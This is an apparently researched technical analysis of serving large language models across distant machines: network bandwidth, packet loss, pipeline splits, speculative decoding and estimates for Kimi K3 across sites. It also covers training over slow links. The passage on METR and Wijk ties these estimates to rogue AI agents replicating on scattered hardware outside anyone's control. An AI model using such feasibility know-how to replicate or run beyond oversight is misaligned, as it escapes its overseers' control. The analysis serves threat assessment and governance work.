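The other methods also helped most on slow links. At 20 Mbit/s, smaller groups raised throughput by 39.5 percent, compression by 18.4 percent, and both together by 76.3 percent. BloomBee reached 67 tokens per second at that speed, 1.76 times as many as Petals. At 500 Mbit/s, neither method helped. These tests slowed the connections inside a data center, apparently without adding long-distance delay. On a real network, with an A100 in California and RTX 4090s in New Jersey and Canada, BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second, 21 percent more than Petals' 89.

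Smaller groups help at 20 Mbit/s because the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data and can use that time to read the weights the extra times that smaller groups require. This seems to contradict Prime Intellect, which argues that smaller groups cannot raise throughput in decode. If memory already limits the number of requests, dividing them into four groups means reading the weights four times to produce the same number of tokens. That argument holds when the time GPUs spend reading weights limits throughput. BloomBee did not split requests this way on its two fastest networks.

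### Idle GPUs and lost packets

BloomBee's tests used short sequences. Guo and colleagues studied chats and coding agents with much longer prompts, and built PipeAxes, a modified version of vLLM, to run them. They connected a machine with RTX 4090s to one with RTX 3090s by Ethernet cable and used software to imitate internet links of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s with round trips of up to 30 milliseconds.

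With ordinary vLLM over a 250 Mbit/s network, the GPUs were idle 81 to 89 percent of the time. vLLM processes long prompts in chunks of up to 4,096 tokens, and for Qwen3-8B the hidden states of one such chunk take up 64 mebibytes, which take 2.15 seconds to send. The next stage is idle until they arrive, and other users' output tokens wait behind the transfer.

Smaller chunks shorten the wait but add work, because the GPU has to read its weights again for every chunk. The added work is especially large for a mixture-of-experts model, since even a small chunk uses nearly all the experts. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, chunks of 128 tokens took almost seven times as much computing time as chunks of 4,096.

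PipeAxes keeps the chunks large but runs them only a few layers at a time, so the GPU can produce output tokens for other users between these steps. It also sends each chunk's hidden states over the network in small pieces, so that output tokens can be sent between the pieces. The receiving GPU starts on the first pieces while the rest are still arriving.

PipeAxes's four-bit compression makes the data 7.5 times smaller than in vLLM. A few numbers in a hidden state are far larger than the rest, and four bits allow only 15 different values here, so a scale wide enough for the largest number would round most of the others to zero. PipeAxes therefore first rotates each group of 64 numbers, which spreads a single large value over all 64 at one eighth of its size. The receiver reverses the rotation.

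In a test on two RTX 3090s at 250 Mbit/s, compression and sending in the background raised output from 75 to 181 tokens per second, but only one of 74 requests met the team's targets, which included an average of at most 100 milliseconds per output token. Letting the receiver start on partial chunks raised that number to 58, though total output rose only to 193 tokens per second. A large gain in throughput therefore doesn't show that a system is fast enough for its users. Even with all its methods in use, PipeAxes left the GPUs waiting about 40 percent of the time at 250 Mbit/s.

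Packet loss was as harmful as low bandwidth. Data crosses the internet in small packets, and some never arrive. On the 250 Mbit/s link, losing 0.3 percent of packets cut throughput from 189.4 to 42.0 tokens per second, and losing 0.5 percent cut it to 34.8. The amount of missing data is negligible, but TCP treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down sharply, then speeds up again over many round trips. It also holds back later data until the resent packet arrives.

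PipeAxes spreads its traffic over several TCP connections, so that packet loss on one doesn't stop the others, and sends urgent output tokens twice. These measures brought throughput back to 89.9 tokens per second at 0.3 percent loss, a little less than half the loss-free speed. Calculations that use only bandwidth and round-trip time would not include the slowdown from packet loss.

### Moving prompts and KV caches

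A long prompt takes much longer to send than an output token because the data for all of its tokens has to cross the link at once. The table shows this for Qwen3-8B on a 250 Mbit/s link, using data sizes from Guo and colleagues. The times exclude network latency.

| What crosses the link | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of one output token | 16 KiB | 0.5 ms |
| Hidden states of a 32,768-token prompt, compressed | 68 MiB | 2.3 s |
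| Hidden states of the same prompt, as vLLM sends them | 512 MiB | 17 s |
| KV cache of the same prompt | 4.5 GiB | 155 s |

Bandwidth matters when processing the prompt but hardly matters when generating each output token, because the 15-millisecond network delay is far longer than the time needed to send the token's data. Running prefill at one site and decode at another requires moving the whole KV cache between them, which a pipeline avoids.

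Data centers often run prefill and decode on separate machines. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) reports transfers of about 256 megabytes per request in its tests. A transfer of that size takes 0.2 seconds at 10 Gbit/s but 8 seconds at 250 Mbit/s. In a conversation with many turns, its method lets the decode machines process new messages themselves when that is better, which avoids sending a cache again at every turn.

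Exo's developers sent the cache layer by layer during prefill. Sending it this way hides the transfer time only if the transfer finishes by the time prefill does, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), which concerns links inside a data center. If the decode machine instead fetches the cache after prefill ends, the full transfer time adds to the wait for the first token.

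This gives a simple test for whether two sites are well enough connected. The link must carry at least

bytes of cache per token × prompt tokens processed per second

DeepSeek R1's cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, and a busy B200 prefill GPU in SemiAnalysis' tests processed about 15,600 tokens per second. Sending the cache as fast as that GPU produces it would take about 1.1 GB/s, or 8.7 Gbit/s. Large data centers can rent such connections, but a home connection is at least 17 times too slow. A slower GPU or a model with a smaller cache would need less bandwidth.

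*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes splitting prefill and decode between data centers. Long prompts with no usable local cache go to a distant cluster with faster chips, which returns the KV cache over a private cloud connection or a dedicated line. The local cluster handles both phases of all other requests. Exchanges within a layer never leave a cluster, so each site still needs its own fast network.

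Another solution is to move the request to the cache. In *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026), the machines share only which prompts they have cached, and a new request goes to a machine with a cached prompt that begins the same way. If that information is out of date, the machine has to recompute part of the prompt, but the answer is still correct. The evaluation simulated only four machines. The method works best when each location can run the complete model, so it doesn't help with a model that is too large for any single location.

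### Guessing several tokens per trip

Speculative decoding suits long distances because one trip through the pipeline can check several tokens. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give a simple formula for the saving. Let *N* be the number of machines, *t*₀ the computing time per token and *t*₁ the delay of each link. Producing *k* tokens one at a time takes

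*k* × (*t*₀ + (*N* − 1) × *t*₁)

If the model checks *k* correct guesses together, the delays occur only once:

*k* × *t*₀ + (*N* − 1) × *t*₁

With four machines, 10 milliseconds of computing per token and 50 milliseconds per link, four tokens take 640 milliseconds by the first formula and 190 by the second. The second formula leaves out the time needed to make and send the guesses. But it also counts checking four tokens as taking four times as long as computing one, which overestimates the computing time for chips that spend most of their time reading weights.

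Song and colleagues measured speedups of up to 2.56 times on programming problems and 2.59 times on math problems, using models with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary speculative decoding was already 2.3 times as fast as no speculation on the same kinds of problems, so their method added about 11 percent. Part of that gain comes from being less strict about unimportant tokens, which can change the output. The machines were connected by 100-gigabit InfiniBand, which has very short delays. The speedups therefore come mainly from reading the weights less often, and the tests do not show how well the method works over the internet.

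In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) split Mistral 7B over the internet to use a rented cloud GPU without sending it any text. An RTX 3090 at the user's site ran the first two and last two layers, and the cloud GPU ran the 28 in between. This protects the text only partially, because a simple attack recovered about 59 percent of the tokens from the hidden states, or 35 percent when the user's machine ran eight layers before sending anything.

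The speed rose from 1.4 to between 13 and 17 tokens per second in several steps:

| Setup | Tokens/s |
|---|---|
| Web requests with data encoded as text | 1.4 |
| More efficient encoding | 3.9 |
| Relay through the local RTX 3090 | 5.3 |
| Permanent connection, binary data | 7.8 |
| Same, with speculative decoding | 8.7 |
| Different cloud provider, no speculative decoding | 10.9 |
| Different cloud provider, with speculative decoding | 13–17 |

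Most of the improvement came from better transport, which made the system 5.6 times faster before any speculation was added. The network route made a large difference too. A third provider's GPU was also in Texas, but the provider sent all connections through a proxy in another state, which raised the round-trip time to 200 to 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second.

The jump from 7.8 to 10.9 is hard to explain. Cunningham attributes it to a shorter round trip, but the two providers' round trips were about 85 and 80 milliseconds, while the time per token fell by 36. The figure of 13 to 17 also comes from interactive sessions. In controlled tests on the A100, speculation raised the speed only from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second. Those tests give a more reliable picture. Without speculation, a token took 120 milliseconds, of which the network took 77, the local GPU 26 and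 the cloud GPU 16. Cunningham's estimate for other distances is

tokens per second = tokens accepted per step / (round-trip time + 43 ms)

which predicts about 16 tokens per second at 20 milliseconds without speculation, and 5 at 150.

Speculation helped so little because few guesses were right. Cunningham used lookahead decoding, which needs no second model. It collects short sequences that the model produces while guessing several positions in parallel, and proposes them when they seem to fit. Each step yielded only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens on average. Generation was 27 percent faster for code, which has many repeated patterns, but no faster for creative writing. Song and colleagues used a small model trained to make guesses and got three to four tokens per step in most of their Qwen3-8B tests.

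*SpecRelay* (2026) describes a different split, with a small model on the user's device and a large one in the cloud. In its account, each round includes the time for the small model to draft tokens, the network round trip and the time for the large model to check the draft. The time per token is this total divided by the number of tokens accepted. If the three parts take equally long and overlap completely, the time falls to a third. The whole large model can stay in one data center, with its fast links, so this is a good way to use a distant model but not to run one on scattered machines.

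### When guessing slows a system down

Chen and colleagues found that speculation can lower throughput, which seems to contradict the other results. The reason is the amount of data. Their small model proposes a whole tree of possible continuations, and each token in the tree has its own hidden state. All of these must cross every link, for every request in the batch. They calculate the bandwidth above which speculation pays off:

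*S** = *B* × (*N* − *a*) × *D* / ((*a* − 1) × *t*ᵣ + (*a* − *m*) × *t*꜀ − *c* / *n*)

The fraction divides the extra data by the time saved. *B* is the number of requests, *N* the number of tokens in each tree, *a* the average number accepted and *D* the size of one hidden state. *t*ᵣ is the delay per transfer, and *t*꜀ is the normal computing time per machine. Checking a tree takes *m* times as long as computing one token, and *c* / *n* is the drafting time divided by the number of machines.

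For LLaMA-30B, *D* is about 13.3 kilobytes. Suppose each tree has 20 tokens and the model accepts three, with 30 milliseconds of delay, 40 milliseconds of computing, *m* = 1.2 and negligible drafting time:

32 requests: 32 × 17 × 13.3 kB ÷ 132 ms = 55 MB/s, or about 440 Mbit/s

1 request: 17 × 13.3 kB ÷ 132 ms = 1.7 MB/s, or about 14 Mbit/s

A single user would benefit on almost any connection, but a batch of 32 would need a very good one. This explains most of the conflict between the results. Cunningham served one request at a time, and Song and colleagues had so much bandwidth that the extra data hardly mattered. Chen and colleagues combined large batches with slow links, where sending the extra data takes longer than the time saved by making fewer trips.

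BloomBee reduces the problem by discarding unlikely guesses after the first machine has processed them, before they cross the next link. This removed 60 percent of the tokens in the tree and kept 96 percent of the acceptance rate. With this change, speculation raised throughput from 104 to 117 tokens per second at 45 Gbit/s and from 102 to 103 at 500 Mbit/s. At 250 Mbit/s, speculation lowered throughput from 95 to 75, and lowered it further when no guesses were discarded. BloomBee's planner therefore turns speculation off on slow connections. Speculation usually won't help an operator who wants high total throughput over home connections, but it is still worth using for a single conversation.

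### Speeds and model sizes so far

The table lists the main results. Total throughput counts output tokens for the whole system. For BloomBee, speed per user is total throughput divided by 32 requests. For PipeAxes, it is the speed that 95 percent of requests reached or exceeded.

| System and model | Machines | Network | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Total throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
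| Petals, BLOOM-176B | 14 mixed servers | Internet, two continents | 0.83 | 0.83, one user |
| Petals, BLOOM-176B | 10 RTX 3090s | Simulated, 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.34 | 3.4, ten users |
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | 3 T4s | Simulated, 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.57 | 1.57, one user |
| Parallax, Qwen3-32B | 5 RTX 5090s, 2 RTX 4090s | Internet, about 10 ms | Not reported | Up to 0.40 requests/s |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | 1 A100, 2 RTX 4090s | Internet, 280 to 643 Mbit/s | 3.4 | 108 |
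| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | 3 RTX 5090s | Simulated, 20 Mbit/s | 2.1 | 67 |
| PipeAxes, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 RTX 4090s, 2 RTX 3090s | Simulated, 250 Mbit/s, 30 ms | 12 | 47 |
| PipeAxes, Qwen3-8B | 1 RTX 4090, 1 RTX 3090 | Simulated, 250 Mbit/s, 30 ms | 11 | 210 |
| Cunningham, Mistral NeMo 12B | 1 RTX 3090, 1 A100 | Internet, 79 ms | 8.7 | 8.7, one user |

These systems reach their highest speeds per user with small models on few machines. Even those speeds are far below the 125 tokens per second that eight-GPU servers gave each user of the much larger DeepSeek R1 while serving many requests at once.

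BLOOM-176B, from the Petals tests of 2023, is still the largest model in the table. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters and, at four bits per weight, needs eight times as much memory as BLOOM did at eight bits. The gap is wider for mixture-of-experts models, since the largest one that Chen and colleagues or Guo and colleagues tested was Mixtral-8×7B, which has about 47 billion parameters, a sixtieth as many as Kimi K3.

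## Estimates of what scattered hardware could run

Scattered hardware can run a model either with a complete replica at each location or with one replica split across several locations. Slow links between locations hardly affect complete replicas, but they delay every token that a split replica produces.

A site with a complete replica of the model only has to receive requests and return answers as text. The median prompt in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions is 88,000 tokens, or about 350 kilobytes at roughly four bytes per token. A 20 Mbit/s home connection can send that in 0.14 seconds. If four sites shared one replica of Kimi K3, processing the same prompt could send 9 to 16 gigabytes over the busiest link.

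Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the INTELLECT-2 project as an example of work that suits replicas. More than 800 nodes generated reasoning text with a 32-billion-parameter model, which fits on one H100 at 16 bits. Larger models need more hardware at every location. Two desktop machines have run a model with 235 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 needs a server with eight of the largest current GPUs. Locations can avoid that requirement by sharing a replica.

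### Three positions on scattered inference

In a 2023 online discussion, one commenter argued that leading models could run only on machines joined by a high-bandwidth bus. The commenter reasoned that machines sharing a model have to send each other activations (intermediate results such as hidden states), and that these are too large for ordinary networks.

Clark, in *Import AI 354*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Petals later that year. He thought it showed that loose collections of mixed hardware might serve large models, contrary to the assumption in much AI policy that companies will serve them from densely connected computers. Petals ran BLOOM-176B on 14 scattered servers, but at only 0.83 tokens per second.

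According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a November 2024 post by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying to a large scale. Rogue agents are those that no person or organization controls. METR's conclusion is about the number of agents, which can grow by adding complete replicas, so METR and the 2023 commenter could both be right.

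The commenter's argument holds for tensor parallelism, but activations are not too large to send between machines in a pipeline. Kimi K3's hidden state has 7,168 numbers, or 14 kilobytes at two bytes each, which a 30 Mbit/s connection sends in 4 milliseconds. With tensor parallelism, the model's 93 layers would need 186 all-reduces per token. Two machines would each send 2.7 megabytes, which takes 0.7 seconds at the same speed, and 186 round trips of 30 milliseconds would add 5.6 seconds.

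The commenter also described 4,000 people with RTX 2060 graphics cards and home connections. That card has 6 gigabytes of memory, while one layer of Kimi K3 takes up about 17 gigabytes. Several homes would have to share each layer and exchange data while computing it, so the commenter's pessimism is justified in this case. But the main obstacle would be the number of trips data makes across the network, rather than the size of the activations.

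### Twenty servers and 10 trillion parameters

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, made a more careful estimate in the comments on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, May 31, 2024). Another commenter had suggested that an ordinary 1 GB/s data-center connection would be enough for a pipeline with good throughput but slow responses.

Wijk assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion one-byte parameters, a quarter of them active for each token, and a hidden state of 32,768 numbers. Twenty servers, each with eight H100s, together hold the model as a pipeline.

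| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data per token | 32,768 numbers × 1 byte | 33 kB |
| Most tokens a link can carry | 1 GB/s ÷ 33 kB | About 30,000 per second |
| Allowance for imperfect use | Half of that | 15,000 per second |
| Arithmetic per token on each server | 2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20) | 250 billion operations |
| Arithmetic per second on each server | 250 billion × 15,000 | 3.75 quadrillion operations |
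| Share of the server's peak | 3.75 ÷ 16 quadrillion | 23 percent |

The arithmetic is correct, and the last step matches Wijk's 20 to 25 percent. The 19 links in a row do not lower the rate, because each can carry different tokens at the same time. The weights also fit in the servers' combined 12.8 terabytes of memory. But Wijk's estimate uses one byte per number, while serving software usually sends two. Sending two would halve the link's rate to about 15,000 tokens per second and the chips' output to about 12 percent of their peak.

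Wijk called 1 GB/s "sort of borderline" and the calculation hasty. It also covers only throughput, not the speed each user would see. Suppose all 15,000 tokens per second are output. Each server needs 19 milliseconds to read its 500 gigabytes of weights, so it must process about 285 requests at a time. Each group of requests takes 380 milliseconds to pass through the 20 stages, and sending its hidden states over the 19 links between them adds another 177 milliseconds. Each user would therefore get less than two tokens per second.

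The pipeline would have to hold more than 8,000 requests at once. After loading the weights, the servers would have 2.8 terabytes of memory left, or about 340 megabytes per request. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, that is enough for contexts of about 4,800 tokens. The 23 percent figure is therefore realistic only for a very large number of short conversations, or for work that is mostly reading prompts.

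### What Kimi K3 would send between servers

Kimi K3 is a good model for updating the estimate because Moonshot has published its dimensions. Most of the results should also apply to its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the two models are similar. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro also has 93 layers, and that the main change to attention is that 24 of them select which earlier tokens to use.

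Kimi K3 is far sparser than Wijk's model, using 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or about one in 27 instead of one in four. If four servers with eight H100s each share the model, each server does about 52 billion operations per token. Wijk warned that greater sparsity could make the bandwidth limit much tighter, because the link has to carry more tokens to keep the chips equally busy.

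Kimi K3 also sends more than one vector between pipeline stages. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to the hidden state, so a single vector carries everything the next layer needs. Kimi K3 instead uses attention residuals, in which each layer sets how much weight to give earlier results. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a version that groups layers into blocks. In that version, every layer needs the original token vector, one sum for each finished block and a running sum for the current block, so all of these have to pass from one stage to the next.

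Grouping layers already saves traffic. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that keeping every layer's output separately would cause considerable pipeline communication in large-scale training.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists a block size of 12, but it is unclear whether this counts full layers or counts the attention and expert parts of each layer separately. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with this design in which the parts count separately, so a block size of eight covers four full layers. Kimi K3's blocks could therefore cover twelve or six full layers. If the servers divide the model after layers 24, 48 and 72, the three links carry 3, 5 and 7 vectors per token with twelve-layer blocks, or 5, 9 and 13 with six-layer blocks.

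The next table repeats Wijk's calculation for the busiest link, with two bytes per number for Kimi K3. The one-vector column shows what an ordinary transformer of the same size would send.

| | Wijk's model | Kimi K3's size, 1 vector | Kimi K3, 7 vectors | Kimi K3, 13 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data per token | 33 kB | 14 kB | 100 kB | 186 kB |
| Most tokens per second at 1 GB/s | 30,500 | 69,800 | 10,000 | 5,400 |
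| Operations per token on each server | 250 billion | 52 billion | 52 billion | 52 billion |
| Share of peak with the link half used | 23% | 11% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Utilization falls by a factor of 15 to 27, mostly because of the extra vectors. Raschka reports that attention residuals add only about 2 percent overhead to inference, but that figure would not apply to slow links. Four-bit compression of the kind Guo and colleagues used would cut the traffic to about a quarter, if Kimi K3 tolerates it as well as the much smaller Qwen3-8B did.

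The arrangement may be useful even at low utilization. Chips rarely come close to their peak during decode anyway, and 32 H100s that produced several thousand output tokens per second would still be useful.

### How much Kimi K3 has to read

Each of Kimi K3's 896 experts per layer has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. The experts in all 92 layers that have them total 2.72 trillion parameters. At four bits each, plus a one-byte scaling factor for every 32 parameters, they take up 1,446 gigabytes. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the complete files at 1,561 gigabytes. The other 115 gigabytes or so are mainly attention and other parts that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

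For one request, the chips read 16 experts in each of those layers, or about 26 gigabytes, plus about 111 gigabytes of other weights, assuming two bytes per parameter. The experts take up most of the memory but account for only a fifth of the 137 gigabytes read per token. With random routing, a batch of 64 requests would use about 68 percent of the experts, and the chips would read 1,100 gigabytes per pass.

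### One server, one building and four distant sites

The table gives decode speeds estimated from memory reads and exchanges between chips. The server in the first row has eight Nvidia B300s, each reading memory at 8 terabytes per second. The other rows use the four H100 servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline between them. All rows assume 5.11 microseconds per all-reduce, the time Taneja and colleagues measured on H200s. The ends of each range correspond to the two possible block sizes.

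| Placement | Speed for a single request (tokens/s) | Speed per user, 64 requests (tokens/s) | Total throughput, 64 requests (tokens/s) | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, NVLink | 320 | 54 | 3,500 | Software overhead and uneven use of experts |
| Four servers in one building, 1 GB/s | 155 | 40–45 | 2,500–2,900 | Software that coordinates the servers |
| Four sites, 30 ms round trip, 1 Gbit/s | 14–15 | 10–12 | 660–740 | Packet loss and the real size of the transfers |
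| Four sites, 100 ms round trip, 1 Gbit/s | 5 | 4 | 270–280 | The same |

These speeds are upper limits, because the estimates leave out most software overhead and the time to read caches. Zhang's experiment suggests how much lower the real speeds would be. To run Qwen2.5-72B, Zhang's eight H100s had to read about 144 gigabytes per token. The same method predicts 6.3 milliseconds per token, but the H100s took 10.1, or 1.6 times as long.

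Reading the cache should add little time for short contexts. Kimi K3's cache takes about 27 kilobytes per token on each GPU, according to SGLang. With 64 requests of 10,000 tokens, each B300 would hold 17 gigabytes of cache and need about 2 milliseconds to read it. The same number of requests at 100,000 tokens would need 173 gigabytes per GPU, more than the B300s have left after loading the weights. vLLM's recipe page for Kimi K3 includes layouts that divide the cache among the GPUs instead of copying it to each one.

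One server is enough to run Kimi K3. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) calls eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips the easiest setup. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips because larger domains with fast links make inference more efficient. That advice is about serving many customers cheaply. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot's own service runs at 62 tokens per second, similar to the estimate for 64 requests on one server. The match may be partly luck, since Moonshot's hardware and batch sizes could be quite different.

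Hyperstack has also run Kimi K3 on 32 H100s in four servers. It split each layer across all 32 chips instead of using a pipeline, and the model answered questions, called tools and read an image. Erdil's formula gives about 35 microseconds for an all-reduce among four such servers, or 6.5 milliseconds for the 186 all-reduces needed for each token. Reading from memory would take 1.3 milliseconds, because all 32 chips read at once. The total of 7.8 milliseconds is longer than the 6.4 estimated for the pipeline. If each all-reduce took an extra 100 microseconds, as in Zhang's test across two servers, speed would drop from about 130 to 38 tokens per second.

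Moving the same servers to four sites adds 60 milliseconds of network delay per token when the round trip is 30 milliseconds. Memory reads and all-reduces take only about 6 milliseconds for a single request, so faster chips would hardly help. With many requests, bandwidth also limits throughput. At 1 Gbit/s, the busiest link can carry about 1,250 tokens per second with twelve-layer blocks and 670 with six-layer blocks. At 100 Mbit/s, the whole system could produce at most about 70 to 125 tokens per second.

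Prompts use the same links, and an 88,000-token prompt that no site had cached would occupy the busiest link for 71 to 131 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. Most of an agent's prompt repeats earlier turns and can stay cached, so a wait this long would mainly occur at the start.

Real internet connections would probably do worse than these estimates, because packet loss more than halved throughput in tests by Guo and colleagues, even with countermeasures. Their results don't show how software would handle Kimi K3's extra vectors.

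Smaller machines make the pipeline longer. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold one Kimi K3 layer, so 93 homes with one card each could form a pipeline. At 15 milliseconds per trip, network delay adds up to 1.4 seconds per token. Sending all the vectors at 100 Mbit/s adds 0.6 to 1 second, and reading the weights at 1 terabyte per second adds 0.14 seconds. Each token would take 2.1 to 2.5 seconds, and the pipeline would stop if any one home failed. Complete copies of a smaller model would be far more practical on such hardware.

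### What slow tokens mean for an agent

An AI agent often has to produce a long chain of tokens in which each step depends on the one before. As a single request, a chain of 100,000 tokens would take an estimated 5 minutes or so on one server, 11 minutes on four servers in one building, 1.9 hours on four sites with 30-millisecond round trips, and almost 6 hours if the round trips took 100 milliseconds. The 93 homes would need two and a half to three days.

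How much this delays a task depends on what else the agent has to wait for. The median answer in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, 413 tokens, takes 8 seconds on one server at 54 tokens per second and 38 seconds across four sites at 11. If the agent then spends 30 seconds running a test, the step takes 38 seconds on one server and 68 across four sites. That is only 1.8 times as long, although the sites generate tokens five times more slowly. An agent that spends most of its time generating tokens and makes few tool calls would slow down by nearly the full factor of five.

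Speculative decoding could recover much of the speed for a single chain. vLLM points to an open add-on model that predicts seven tokens ahead for Kimi K3. If each pass yielded three tokens, about the low end of what Song and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, four sites with 30-millisecond round trips could reach 31 to 35 tokens per second, not counting prediction time. With 64 requests, the links would carry eight tokens for every three produced, limiting total throughput to about 250 to 470 tokens per second, less than without speculation.

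Slowness matters more when an agent has competitors. A single server running TileRT has reached 494 tokens per second with GLM-5, a model about a quarter the size of Kimi K3. An agent running across four distant sites would be at a large disadvantage in work that rewards a quick response, such as trading or defending a network during an attack.

Delay matters much less when work divides into many independent pieces, as in processing documents, trying many solutions to a problem or generating training data. Four sites could run 64 separate tasks at 10 to 12 tokens per second each and produce around 2.4 to 2.7 million tokens per hour. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect used a pipeline to generate data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the model that generates answers is often two to five updates behind the newest version, so training can continue while answers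 are still arriving.

### Why training can use slower links

Training needs far more computation than inference, but that doesn't necessarily make it harder to scatter, because copies of a model can train separately for a long time before they exchange anything. Epoch AI describes DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own copy on different data and the sites then combine their changes. In the original experiments, the copies could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

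INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, used this method with 100 steps between exchanges. Its sites trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7. An extra 100-millisecond round trip would barely lengthen this 45-minute cycle. When four sites decode with Kimi K3 at the same round-trip time, network travel takes 200 of the 208 milliseconds per token.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled larger training runs over connections with 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth and 100 milliseconds of latency. Latency had no significant effect, because sending the updates takes far longer than a round trip. A run of 10²⁵ operations cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. Much of the extra cost arises because the copies of the model diverge during training, and combining their separate changes teaches the model less than training one copy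 on the same data.

The model's efficiency at very large scales is extrapolated, but an actual training run provides some evidence. The Covenant-72B run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters, spent 94.5 percent of its time computing and compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. By contrast, a single request to Kimi K3 running across four sites would spend only about 9 percent of its time on computation, even with 30-millisecond round trips.

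The difference arises because training text already exists, so the model can process thousands of tokens together, as in prefill, without waiting for its own output as it must in decode. Training can also succeed with slightly out-of-date weights.

This advantage is smaller when the model is too large for one site and the sites have to train it as a pipeline, because they then send activations forward and corrections back for every batch. Epoch AI cites a "square-cube law" that helps larger models. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it sends but roughly quadruples its arithmetic, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

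Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model designed for slow links. Its activations stay within a small set of patterns, which makes the data sent between stages up to 100 times smaller. A frontier model trained this way could avoid most of the bandwidth problem Kimi K3 has on scattered sites, but distance would still limit its speed for a single request.
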